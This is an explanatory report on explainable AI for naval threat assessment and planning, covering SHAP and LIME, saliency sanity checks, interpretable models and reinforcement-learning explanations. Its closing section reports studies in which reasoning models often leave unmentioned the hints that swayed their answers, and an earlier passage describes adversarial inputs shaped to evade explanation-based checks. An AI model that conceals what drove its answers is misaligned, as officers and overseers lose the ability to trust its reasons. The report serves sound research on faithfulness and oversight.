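Suppose such a model adds 0.001 to the threat score for every knot of speed, and an aircraft is flying at 400 knots. If the baseline is drones averaging 150 knots, speed contributes 0.001 × (400 − 150) = +0.25 and looks like a strong reason for alarm. If the baseline is airliners averaging 450 knots, speed contributes −0.05 and looks mildly reassuring. An officer who sees only "speed: +0.25" cannot tell which baseline the software used.

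Correlated features cause a deeper problem. Go back to the network that relied on track 2206's bearing, and suppose that it uses nothing else. The hostile aircraft in its training data also tended not to answer IFF. There are two common ways to fill the gaps, and both can mislead:

- The software can fill them with values that usually go with the known features. Knowing that an aircraft is silent then makes the dangerous bearing more likely, which raises the expected score. SHAP credits the missing reply, although the network never used it.
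- The software can fill them as if the features were unrelated, which is what Lundberg and Lee's practical shortcuts do. The missing reply then correctly gets nothing. But with a more complicated network, the software ends up scoring aircraft that cannot exist, such as one that sends an airliner's code while flying five metres above the waves. The network has never seen anything like it, so its score may be meaningless, and that score goes into the average.

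Two methods can also give different weights for the same output. If LIME counts only the closest variations of the invented aircraft, those with at most one feature removed, it gives A, B and C weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. If it counts all eight combinations equally, the weights are 0.325, 0.325 and 0.125. SHAP gives 0.333, 0.333 and 0.133. Lundberg and Lee consider it a defect that LIME sets its closeness values by rule of thumb, because its weights then generally differ from the Shapley values. But 0.5 is the correct answer for a TAO who wants to know how far the score would fall if the IFF reply were present. The methods measure different things, and an officer who sees only a bar labelled "importance" cannot tell which one it shows.

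In this example, every version ranks the features the same way. But Natarajan and Nambiar ran LIME and a variant of it on a sonar image with the same settings and got visibly different patches. They preferred the variant because its patches lay closer to the object. Choosing on that basis selects for explanations that look right to a person, whether or not they reflect what the network did.

### Inputs that an enemy has shaped

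An enemy can influence an explanation by manipulating the model's input. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) lists adversaries who use deception to defeat algorithms among the normal conditions of military work, along with noisy and erroneous data. Even simple deception can work. If a hostile aircraft flies along an airlane and sends a civilian code, the network may rate it as harmless. A faithful explanation will then give the officer the airlane and the code as reasons, so the software will appear to support the enemy's deception.

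More technical attacks make tiny changes to a signal, calculated to push a network towards the wrong answer. An explanation may help to reveal them. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports tests on a network that identifies how a radio signal carries its information. As the researchers strengthened the attack, the Shapley values of the signal's data points fell and more of them turned negative. A ship could use such a shift as a warning. But the researchers chose the attack themselves, and an enemy who knew about the check could look for changes that leave the Shapley values looking normal.

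### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can look right but be wrong, so someone has to test it against the network. One simple test is to hide the patches that a heat map marks as important and run the network again. If the score for "mine" falls much further than it does when the tester hides random patches of the same size, the map has marked something that the network uses. This test shares a weakness with SHAP. An image with hidden patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

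In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so the heat map should change completely. If it hardly changes, it cannot have been showing what the network learned. The researchers also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which should change a useful map too. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights. Such a map could outline a ship's hull even if the network had never learned to recognise a ship. The finding does not cover plain Grad-CAM, the method that Soti and colleagues used.

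One defence of heat maps comes from *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which found that methods that leave the backward-flowing signals unmodified do respond when the model's weights change. On this evidence, only particular methods fail, and a buyer can avoid them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) goes further and argues that the test's result depends on the images used. The researchers trained networks on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted that object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation passed. This shows that a method can fail one test and still give useful maps on another task, but a navy would need to know that its own task is one where the maps are useful.

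Nobody knows the correct explanation for a model's output on a real sonar image, so several groups test explanation methods on synthetic data, where the tester knows it beforehand. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) takes this approach. The tester still has to define what a correct explanation should highlight in an image, such as the whole object or only its edge. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares several such definitions and finds that the verdict on a method depends on the evaluation settings. A supplier could therefore choose a definition that favours its product.

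A navy could reduce that freedom by planting a fault. Its testers could train a copy of a mine classifier on images in which every mine lies on rippled sand, confirm that the copy classifies empty rippled sand as a mine, and then check whether the explanation marks the sand. For track 2206, they could train a network that depends on the bearing and check whether the explanation shows that dependence. A method that missed a planted fault would be a poor choice for finding one the testers didn't know about. The published naval examples are much less rigorous. Soti and colleagues report no test of faithfulness, and Basha and Nambiar relied on looking at the pictures.

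A method that passed would be worth using ashore, where engineers can examine hundreds of outputs and follow up anything odd. But a method that is faithful on average can still give a wrong explanation for a particular aircraft. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the reason part of the decision. In *From Signals to Evidence*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a sonar system that first states the acoustic evidence, such as how fast a ship's propeller shaft is turning, and then identifies the ship from that statement. They have tested it only on simulated recordings of four vessels.

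## Can a decision aid be built to reason in terms an officer can check?

An officer can check the reasoning of an interpretable model because the steps the officer reads are the ones the software took. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method, so it can misreport what a network did. Engineers were building interpretable decision aids for naval use long before neural networks became common. Gadbois (1988) wrote a threat-assessment program that explained its conclusions in text and let users change which threats it looked for while it was running. An officer who disagreed with one of its reasons could therefore adjust the program, which a post-hoc explanation such as a heat map does not allow.

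### Starting from the cues officers use

The rule-based program that Liebhaber and Feher describe copies the way US Navy air-defence officers judge an aircraft. It begins with a template, a description of how one type of aircraft, such as an airliner, normally behaves. The template lists the relevant cues, the expected range of values for each and a baseline threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The program then works as follows:

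1. It compares the track with the template on the six most important cues.
2. For each cue, it moves the threat rating up or down by an amount based on experienced officers' judgements.
3. If a value is outside the expected range, it lowers a separate score for how well the template fits.
4. If all six cues are as expected, it stops. Otherwise it goes on to the less important cues until the fit recovers or the cues run out.

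The table applies this to track 2206, the unidentified aircraft near an airlane, using an airliner template. The speed adjustment is Liebhaber and Feher's figure for an aircraft near a coast, and the other numbers are invented. The table omits cues that change nothing.

| Cue | Track 2206 | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for an airliner | | 2.0 |
| IFF | No reply | +1.5 |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet | +0.8 |
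| Airlane | Just outside | +0.5 |
| Speed | 250 knots | +0.2 |
| **Threat rating** | | **5.0** |

A TAO who distrusts the ship's IFF can subtract 1.5 and get 3.5. The result is correct because the program added exactly 1.5 for the missing reply. Subtracting a SHAP value in the same way could give a wrong answer.

Liebhaber and Feher specify that the screen must list the same cues the program uses. They propose a bar beside each cue, on the left if the cue raises the rating and on the right if it lowers the rating. Officers also asked for a history of the rating and of the track's previous numbers, which might have helped on Vincennes, where the airliner's track number changed.

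This program copies officers' bad habits as well as their good ones, so its reasoning can be readable and still be flawed. The officers in the studies kept their first template even when the data conflicted with it. In about 36% of the cases where a value surprised them, they reconciled it with the template, for example by supposing another cause for the reading or guessing the pilot's intent. A surprise in one important cue also affected them more than the overall pattern. Software that follows the same procedure may make the same mistakes, and an officer checking it might approve them because he would have reasoned the same way.

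The evidence that the program works is also thin. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with officers' ratings, which measures agreement with officers rather than success at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones. A correlation of that size would give the reported significance level, p = 0.022, with ten data points, so the comparison probably covered only about ten aircraft. More reassuringly, the program rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones.

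### SABER and its rival explanations

A decision aid can help keep an officer from settling on a single idea by showing several. *Explanation-based decision support in real time situations* (Hair, Pickslay and Chow, 1992) describes SABER, a tool then under development for US Navy command systems. SABER built alternative explanations for incomplete or inconsistent data and judged them by simplicity, completeness and significance.

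Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed officers a draft SABER window. It displayed up to three possible intentions side by side, such as attack, harassment and an aircraft in distress. Under each, it listed the supporting evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. In the sample screen, "attack" meant assuming that the aircraft's fire-control radar had malfunctioned, while "distress" meant assuming that its IFF, radio and navigation had all failed. An officer could compare these assumptions without knowing how the software ranked the intentions.

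The window left out the evidence against each intention. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, reports that a later display called "Basis for Assessment" included it.

Rummel interviewed 16 commanding officers and TAOs. Of the 11 who chose between two versions of the SABER window, nine preferred the full lists of evidence to shorter lists showing only the evidence that distinguished the intentions. Some felt that the system should not withhold information.

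Several officers doubted they would use the window. One said that it took time to use, and that anyone who had the time wouldn't need it. Another thought it useful only for checking the software or for "academic reconstruction exercises". Others saw a use for it away from the moment of decision, to brief a captain who had just been called to the CIC or to catch up at the start of a watch. These are opinions about draft screens, and Rummel did not measure whether the window improved decisions.

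The most damaging comment came from an officer who pointed out that a real attacker would try to look harmless for as long as possible, while an aircraft sent to harass the ship would try to look dangerous. SABER could therefore list its evidence accurately and still rank the harassing aircraft as the greater threat.

### A design that answers objections

Irandoust and Benaskeur's design for the Canadian navy deals with a later step, deciding which target to engage first. Its recommended firing order can differ from its threat ranking because the order also depends on the ship's options against each target.

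In the earlier example, the software advised firing at missile A before the more dangerous B, because A would otherwise enter the fire-control radar's blind zone. Suppose the ship has three options against B now and two against A, and would still have two against B after engaging A. Firing at B first would leave no options against A, so it scores 3 × 0 = 0, while firing at A first scores 2 × 2 = 4.

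The reason is sometimes weaker. If the ship would still have one option against A after engaging B, the scores would be 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4. The recommendation would be the same, but an officer might sensibly overrule it. The sequence formula has no term for how dangerous each missile is, so a small advantage in options outweighs any difference in danger. Irandoust and Benaskeur say the advice in their example holds unless the ship is much less likely to destroy A than B.

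They call it an "expectation failure" when the software recommends something other than what the officer had in mind. They expect this to happen often, because a person can consider only a few constraints at a time while the software can check many. To address this, they have the software save the constraints that the officer's preferred plan would violate. It divides them into hard constraints, which nobody can relax during the engagement, and soft ones, which somebody might.

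| Constraint | Type | What the officer might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Hard | |
| No ammunition | Hard | |
| Weapon not lethal enough or unsuited to the target | Hard | |
| Supporting equipment in use | Soft | Free it |
| Weapon assigned to another target | Soft | Reassign it |
| Damage | Soft | Repair it |
| Blind zone, obstruction or out of range | Soft | Wait, or move the ship |
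| Low predicted chance of a kill | Soft | Wait |

The software chooses what to tell the officer in this way:

1. While working out the plan, it stores every constraint that ruled out an alternative.
2. If any of them is hard, it shows that one and leaves out the soft ones.
3. If all of them are soft, it shows a fixed number, such as two, that the officer is most likely to ask about.
4. If the officer objects, it gives the remaining reasons one at a time.

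Suppose the software advises against engaging an object. It reports that the object is in the blind zone of one fire-control radar and that the other is assigned to another target. The officer suggests waiting until the object leaves the blind zone, and the software answers that by then the object will be out of the weapon's range. The officer then suggests turning the ship. The software might answer that there isn't enough time, or that the turn would put a more dangerous object in the blind zone.

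Irandoust and Benaskeur first tried to organise these reasons with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which breaks an argument into parts such as a claim, its data and the rule that connects them. They found that the scheme did not account for what the listener already believed. An officer who wants to fire at B needs to know why his own plan would fail, not how missiles are guided, so they added the sequence of argument, objection and response.

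This is a good way to explain a firing order because the reasons come from checks the software actually made. But the design selects the reasons predicted to be most persuasive. An officer could receive two true reasons for the plan without learning that it has a low chance of success. A navy could reduce this problem by requiring the software to also show the strongest reason against its recommendation.

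Treating the rules of engagement as a hard constraint is also risky. Several officers Rummel interviewed said that real rules of engagement would not fit in a small table, and one captain called them "incompatible with digital thinking". A programmer who turns such rules into a yes-or-no test has to interpret them. The officer should be able to see and dispute that interpretation, especially since the design gives no further arguments once it has shown a hard constraint.

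It is unclear whether officers ever tested the argumentation module. Irandoust and Benaskeur report no user trial and describe the system as still under design. In 2011 Benaskeur and colleagues kept the engageability check as a filter on hard constraints. They had a laboratory for measuring how new decision aids affected officers' decisions. The laboratory belonged to a programme that, according to *INCOMMANDS TDP* (McFadden, 2011), was meant to develop and evaluate decision aids for the command teams of Canada's Halifax-class frigates.

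A Canadian trial compared software that only recommended actions with software that acted unless the operators intervened. Ho reports in *Naval operations room director team structure for employing advanced threat evaluation* that the results favoured more automation, but that the navy would have to address trust in it. Irandoust and Benaskeur had designed their module to build that trust, but a comparison of automation levels can't show whether the module would have done so.

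### Readable models that learn from data

The systems above depend on people to write the rules. Several newer kinds of model learn from data, and a person can still read them, at least when they are small.

A rule list is a series of "if" statements that the software tries in order. The learning algorithm chooses the conditions and their order from past examples. For aircraft it might produce this invented list:

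1. If the track gives a valid military IFF reply, rate it friendly.
2. Otherwise, if it is below 1,000 feet and closing at more than 400 knots, rate it high.
3. Otherwise, if it gives no IFF reply and is outside an airlane, rate it medium.
4. Otherwise, rate it low.

Track 2206 stops at rule 3, so the officer needs to read only one line. But the list treats an aircraft ten metres outside the airlane very differently from one ten metres inside. A list of 300 rules would also be hard to follow, because an officer reading rule 212 would need to know that the first 211 did not apply.

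An additive model works more like Liebhaber and Feher's program, but it learns the adjustments from data:

rating = baseline + *f*₁(speed) + *f*₂(altitude) + *f*₃(bearing) + …

Each *f* is a curve that an engineer can plot. If a model had learned to rate aircraft from one stretch of coast as more threatening, the bearing curve would have a bump there. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a real case. Hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively, so those patients did better, and a model of this kind learned that asthma itself lowered the risk of dying. Doctors could see the error in the model and remove it, but it could have gone unnoticed in a neural network trained on the same records.

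A plain additive model cannot represent features that matter more together than apart. In the invented network used earlier to explain SHAP, closing fast and not answering IFF each raised the score by 0.2 alone, but together they raised it by 0.6. Adding up the separate effects of all three features gives the aircraft 0.6, although the network scored it 0.9. If the engineer adds one term for the combination of closing fast and IFF silence, the additive model gives 0.8 and matches the network exactly for the other seven possible combinations of the three features. The model loses little accuracy and still fits on one line, but a real network with 18 cues could have far more combinations that matter.

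A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain facts affect one another, with a table of probabilities for each. Suppose that 2% of unidentified aircraft in an area are hostile. Hostile aircraft fail to answer IFF 90% of the time and others 10% of the time. The probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.16.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ship's own IFF has failed, in which case no aircraft would appear to answer. A missing reply is then much weaker evidence, and the probability falls to about 0.05. Gettysburg's crew needed this kind of correction, but the software could make it only if somebody had included a possible IFF failure in the diagram and given it a realistic probability.

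An evidential network can also represent ignorance. It can assign some belief to "hostile", some to "not hostile", and leave the rest uncommitted when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Hammond built a prototype for the Australian defence department, described in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*. He considered the approach more likely to give realistic threat priorities, but warned that it is significantly more complex mathematically. *Explainability in threat assessment with evidential networks and sensitivity spaces* (Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme, 2020) treats explaining such a network as a research problem in its own right, so a diagram with labelled boxes may not be enough for an officer.

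### Cognitive Shadow

Cognitive Shadow, which researchers from Thales and two Canadian universities are developing for maritime surveillance, fits a model to the way an expert classifies cases. It then recommends what that expert would usually decide, or flags a new decision that differs. This can help even the expert being modeled, who may get tired or distracted. Whether anyone can read the software's reasoning depends on the type of model, since a person can follow a short decision tree but not a large neural network. The developers have also added a second model that uses patterns in the first one's errors to predict when it will be unreliable.

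*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline data for a test of the software. The 35 participants, nearly all students, classified simulated vessels in 12-minute scenarios without AI advice. Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its identification transmitter was on. A vessel was "friendly" if up to two features were suspicious, "uncertain" if three or four were, and "suspect" if five or more were. The features changed during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking them.

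The participants classified about 81% of the vessels correctly, and their errors tended to underrate the threat. In the hardest scenario, they missed about 40% of the suspect vessels. This could be a problem for software that learns from their decisions, because a model that copies people can smooth out their random lapses but will also learn this consistent bias. In this task, a program that counted suspicious features would have classified every vessel correctly, and anyone could have checked its answer.

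The study does not test explanations. Schulze and colleagues plan to add Cognitive Shadow's recommendations in the next phase and a confidence value in the one after that. The confidence value may help people decide when to rely on the software, but they will not learn from it why the software classified a vessel as suspect.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Rudin argues that a model does not have to give up accuracy to be understandable, although many engineers assume it does. Her claim is strongest for structured data (tables of meaningful features, such as speed and altitude). On such data, she argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once engineers have prepared the data properly. One of her examples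 is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted whether people would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use.

Rudin's theoretical argument is that a limited data set usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. Her practical argument, which the asthma case illustrates, is that engineers who can see what a model has learned can find and correct mistakes in the data, so the readable model may end up more accurate in use.

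She is equally critical of post-hoc explanations, because an explanation that doesn't match the network perfectly gives the officer some wrong information. If it did match perfectly, the navy could use the explanation and discard the network.

The argument applies well to threat rating, because an air track is a short list of named cues and officers already disagree so much about ratings that a slightly better fit may mean little. But readable models are only often, not always, as accurate as neural networks, and finding an accurate one can take more work than training a network. A navy could settle the matter for its own data by training both on the same tracks and comparing them on tracks from a coast absent from the training data. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Until someone does, a supplier who claims that only a neural network is accurate enough should have to show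 how much accuracy the readable model loses.

Building such an aid is harder when the input is a raw sonar or camera image. An image 500 pixels wide and 500 high has 250,000 values, none of which means anything alone. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them, so a rule about one pixel's brightness would be useless. Engineers can first take meaningful measurements from the image, such as the lengths of an object on the seabed and its sonar shadow, and give those to a simple model. An analyst can check both lengths with a ruler on the screen. However, the measurements leave out anything the engineers did not think of, such as the object's surface texture, which a neural network might have learned to use.

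Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, proposed another approach in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to choose a label. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on photographs of birds. An officer could see which training picture the network had matched to a ship's bow and check the sum. But the network still determines what counts as similar, so it could match two pictures of a mine because of the sand around them.

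### Letting a network classify and rules decide

A practical compromise is to use a network where the data are raw and explicit rules for everything after that. Suppose a network examines a camera image and returns "fast attack craft, 0.87". A rule then recommends warning the vessel if three conditions hold:

- the network has given it a military label with a score above 0.8
- it is within five nautical miles and closing
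- it has not answered two radio calls.

The officer can check the distance on the radar and ask the radio operator about the calls, but can't check how the network chose the label "military vessel", which is also the condition most likely to be wrong. If the screen shows "military vessel, closing, no answer" as three equal reasons, the officer may treat the network's guess as a fact. The "F-14" label on Vincennes's large screen was similarly displayed without any sign of its doubtful source. The decision aid should show which words came from the network.

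Updating the opaque network can also change the aid's recommendations. If a new version scores the same vessel 0.79, the recommendation disappears, although nothing has changed at sea and nobody has edited a rule. A certifier who reviewed only the rules would miss this, so every new version of the network needs testing with the rules that use its output.

Engineers can make the opaque part of the system smaller by having the network detect features a person can see, such as a gun on the foredeck or two masts, and using rules to derive the type of vessel from them. The officer can then look for the gun through the periscope. But the engineers have to choose the list of features beforehand. If it includes "gun" but not "harpoon", the network may label a whaling boat's harpoon as a gun, and the rules will then classify the boat as a warship. The officer could still catch that mistake by looking,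 which would be harder if the network had returned only "patrol boat".

Rules can also limit what a network may recommend. A navy could forbid the software from recommending an attack on any aircraft that is inside an airlane and sending a civilian code. A certifier could test that rule without understanding the network. An enemy who learned of the rule could fly along the airlane with a civilian code, so the officer would need to be able to override the rule. Chalmers (1998), in *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*, warned designers of the Canadian frigate's system more generally that operators have to handle situations that neither the designers nor doctrine foresaw, so the software must leave operators room to improvise.

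A learned threat classifier could be combined with Irandoust and Benaskeur's module in the same way. The module could then explain correctly why the ship should fire at aircraft A before aircraft B, but not why the classifier had labelled either aircraft hostile. If that classification were wrong, the module's reasons for the firing order could all be sound and the ship would still be firing at the wrong aircraft.

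## Can planning agents and language models explain the plans they recommend?

A label such as "hostile" is already right or wrong when it appears on the screen, but a plan's merit depends on what happens over the following hours or days, including how the enemy reacts to it. If each side has three options at each of five steps, events can unfold in 9⁵, or 59,049, different ways. Software that recommends a first move has to judge it by some summary of those futures, and an explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of them.

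### What the US Navy has in use and what it plans

The US Navy's fleet commanders direct their forces from ten Maritime Operations Centers (MOCs). Officials disagree about whether AI already recommends plans there. On 20 April 2026 Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, who directs warfighting integration on the Navy staff, said the centres already used AI to generate courses of action by modelling possible responses to an enemy's moves, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026). She said they also used it to make sense of large amounts of data and to automate exchanges between machines.

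Taylor reports that at the same conference that day, Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, the commander of Naval Information Forces, still treated AI that recommends courses of action as future work. In February he had said that AI could also help predict an enemy's plans and pair weapons with targets, according to MeriTalk's *Navy Targets Full Certification of Fleet MOCs by 2027* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual* reports that he discussed operational planning with reporters at the February event and said there was "probably some AI to be done there".

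Both admirals may be right, because one centre could be using a tool that the other nine lack. BryerJoyner also said that the Navy sends teams to solve a particular fleet commander's problem and then considers how to spread the solution. Neither admiral named a product in these reports, said how many centres had one, or said whether a commander had acted on its advice. The only evidence that such tools are in use is one official's statement. A manual to standardise the centres' work, including their use of AI, was still a plan in February.

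The clearest demand for explanations comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. In May 2025 it asked companies for software to score confidence in each track and recommend where to send ships, aircraft and satellites. DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers* (2025) reports that the recommendations should take into account communications bandwidth, sensor reliability, the model's past performance and which watchstanders are available. Staff should be able to adjust the model's goals and constraints in ordinary language, and the model's decision-making should be "maximally interpretable and/or explainable".

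The "and/or" lets a supplier offer either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation, and "maximally" sets no standard that a tester could measure. The adjustable goals may be more useful, because a planner who tells the software to give fuel less weight and sees the recommended route change learns something true about how the software ranks routes. The software would have to show which number it changed, because it could misinterpret the instruction.

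GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge* reports that BryerJoyner also said staff must understand how the AI develops its recommendations, and that the Navy gives high priority to reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Many staff already have access to such models. The Decoder puts the daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, at 1.5 million in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch the previous December. Their uses range from office tasks to military planning. The figure covers the whole department and does not show how many people asked for a plan, but a staff officer could plausibly get one from a general chatbot not bought for that purpose.

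Public work from other countries is mostly research. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* (Chance, Pender and colleagues) describes a British approach, not specifically naval, that predicts how an enemy might respond to a candidate plan. Livsey (2025) wrote in *Thinking Before Sinking*, a review for a British naval journal, that operations rooms were still fundamentally like those of the 1980s, with software doing some of the tracking and threat evaluation and people putting much of the rest together. Australia's defence science agency funded research on extracting reasons from an AI planning agent. The results led to a three-year project on complex maritime scenarios, according to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*. Little comparable detail is public about French and Chinese naval planning aids.

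### Agents trained by trial and reward

Some planning software learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts a network so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers choose the rewards, but nobody writes the plan. In many designs the software also learns to predict the total reward that will follow an action, called its Q-value:

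Q = expected value of (*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …)

Each *r* is the reward at a later step, and γ is slightly less than 1, so distant rewards count for less.

A single Q-value explains very little. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed splitting the Q-value into named parts and comparing them with the same parts for another action. For example, if an agent recommended a southern route for a convoy when the staff expected a northern one, the staff could compare the parts for the two routes.

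| Part of the expected reward | North | South | South minus north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving on time | +6.0 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| Submarine attack | −4.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| Fuel | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **+1.5** | **+2.5** | **+1.0** |

For a short explanation, the software can list only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here one is enough, because the lower submarine risk (+3.0) outweighs the delay and the extra fuel (together −2.0).

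The staff can learn more if the software shows how it calculated the −4.0. Suppose it predicts a 40% chance of a successful attack in the north and 10% in the south, and its designers set the penalty for a successful attack at 10. The northern route becomes better if its risk falls below 30%, because at 30% its score is 6.0 − 0.5 − (10 × 0.3) = 2.5, the same as the southern route's. An officer who learns that the submarine has left the north can see that the recommendation may no longer hold. The officer can also dispute the penalty of 10, which is someone's judgement of what a ship and its crew are worth.

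The enemy's reaction could reverse the result, because the submarine may move south if convoys keep going there. If the two risks swap, north scores 4.5 and south −0.5. The explanation therefore has to include the software's assumptions about how the enemy will react.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, applied similar ideas to civilian navigation. They trained an agent in simulation to steer towards a waypoint past up to six other ships, choosing a rudder angle every five seconds. The agent gained reward for heading towards the waypoint and lost reward when another ship entered a zone reaching about 2.2 km ahead of its own ship and 0.5 km astern. The discount factor γ was 0.98, so a penalty ten minutes away counted for about 9% of an immediate one.

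The software has two networks, an "actor" that steers and a "critic" that predicts Q. Yoshioka and Hashimoto built the critic as a sum, with one part for the waypoint and one for each other ship:

Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

A display can then colour each ship by how dangerous the critic rates it. Comparing each part of the critic's estimate with its value if the ship held its course can show the purpose of a turn. In one run, the agent turned right at 600 seconds, which improved the collision-avoidance part. At 750 seconds it turned left, which improved the waypoint part but worsened the collision-avoidance part. An officer could see from this that the ship was returning to its route even though doing so increased the danger of collision.

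But the actor steers the ship, and the critic only rates its actions. The actor learned to choose actions that the critic rates highly, but if the actor failed to do so in some situation, the display would give reasons that did not produce the turn. Adding up the parts also treats the danger from each ship separately. If a tanker blocks the turn that would later take the ship clear of a ferry, the danger from the ferry depends on the tanker, but the ferry's part of the sum contains no information about the tanker.

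A watch officer might also ask why the agent did not slow down. It could not, because it controls only the rudder, but a comparison with holding course would not reveal this. The named parts also could not show whether a turn followed the international collision regulations, because none of the rewards referred to them. A naval planning agent trained without a reward for following the rules of engagement would have the same gap in its explanations.

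Yoshioka and Hashimoto also tried a measure based on attention, a mechanism in the actor that gives each surrounding ship a share of influence over the steering. The shares always add up to 1, so once the danger had passed, an overtaking ship that posed little risk received nearly all of the attention. To correct this, they multiplied each share by the critic's rating of the danger. The result resembled the first measure at about 600 seconds but followed a different trend between 200 and 500 seconds. It is unclear which measure was more accurate during that period because they left expert evaluation to future work. They call the system comprehensible to seafarers but do not report testing it with them.

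*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes explanations that show the person supervising an autonomous ship alternative trajectories and highlight which features of the planner's cost function favored the chosen one. If the planner did choose its path by that cost, those features are the reasons for the choice, as in an interpretable model. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists collision-avoidance research using fuzzy logic, fault trees and deep reinforcement learning. The engineer's choice of method also determines what kind of reasons the officer can get.

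For a plan that lasts days, the most useful explanation may be a forecast of the events it depends on. A chart could show where the convoy should be every six hours and where the software predicts danger. If the chart predicts a quiet first night and a periscope appears, the staff know that the plan's assumptions have failed. But an actor network like Yoshioka and Hashimoto's only turns the present situation and the last few steps into a rudder angle. It doesn't store a forecast, so another program has to run the agent forward in a simulator to draw the chart.

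The simulator may itself be wrong. *Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025), the German study that Livsey reviewed, used AI agents to control both a frigate escorting a tanker and the fast attack craft trying to intercept it. The agents learned from repeated simulations. Livsey noticed that the attackers closed in with little regard for the best range for their weapons. One craft carried missiles with a range of 150 miles but came close enough for the frigate's short-range guns to destroy it. An explanation that the frigate should rely on its guns because attackers come within range would have accurately described what its agent had learned, but acting on that explanation could have led to the loss of a real frigate.

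### What a language model's reasons are worth

A language model writes text piece by piece, calculating at each point what is likely to come next. If an officer asks for a plan and then for the reasons, the model produces both in this way. The officer can judge whether the reasons are good arguments for the plan, but nothing in this process guarantees that they reflect how the model produced it. If the model gives submarines as a reason, the officer can't assume that it would have recommended a different plan without them.

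Some models write out intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a rationale written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. To test whether it discloses what influenced the answer, researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. They pick out the cases in which the hint influenced the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

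In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its working text mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced both.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines models with publicly available weights. It covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, and counts mentions of the hint separately in the working text and the final answer.

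| Where the text mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The answer did not mention the hint in 67% of these cases. In about 12%, neither the answer nor the working text mentioned it. The hint appeared only in the answer in about 0.5% of cases, compared with the roughly 4% expected if mentions in the two places were unrelated. When only one of the two mentioned the hint, it was almost always the working text.

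These figures cover only cases in which a hint had already influenced the answer, so they do not mean that two-thirds of a model's reasons are false. The study also counts keywords, and a text can contain a keyword without acknowledging that the answer depends on the hint. Keyword counting may partly explain why the working texts did so much better than in the 2025 study, though the models were also different. Neither study tested military plans.

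*Lie to Me* (2026) also found that acknowledgements of hints were more common in working texts than in answers, and that the rates varied substantially between families of models. In every family, acknowledgements were less common for hints that applied social pressure than for hints that involved breaking a rule. This is worrying for a headquarters, where staff usually know the senior officer's opinion. If a planner types "the admiral favours the southern route", the model might recommend that route and justify it with sound arguments about submarines, without mentioning the admiral's preference. The admiral could then mistake his own opinion for independent advice.

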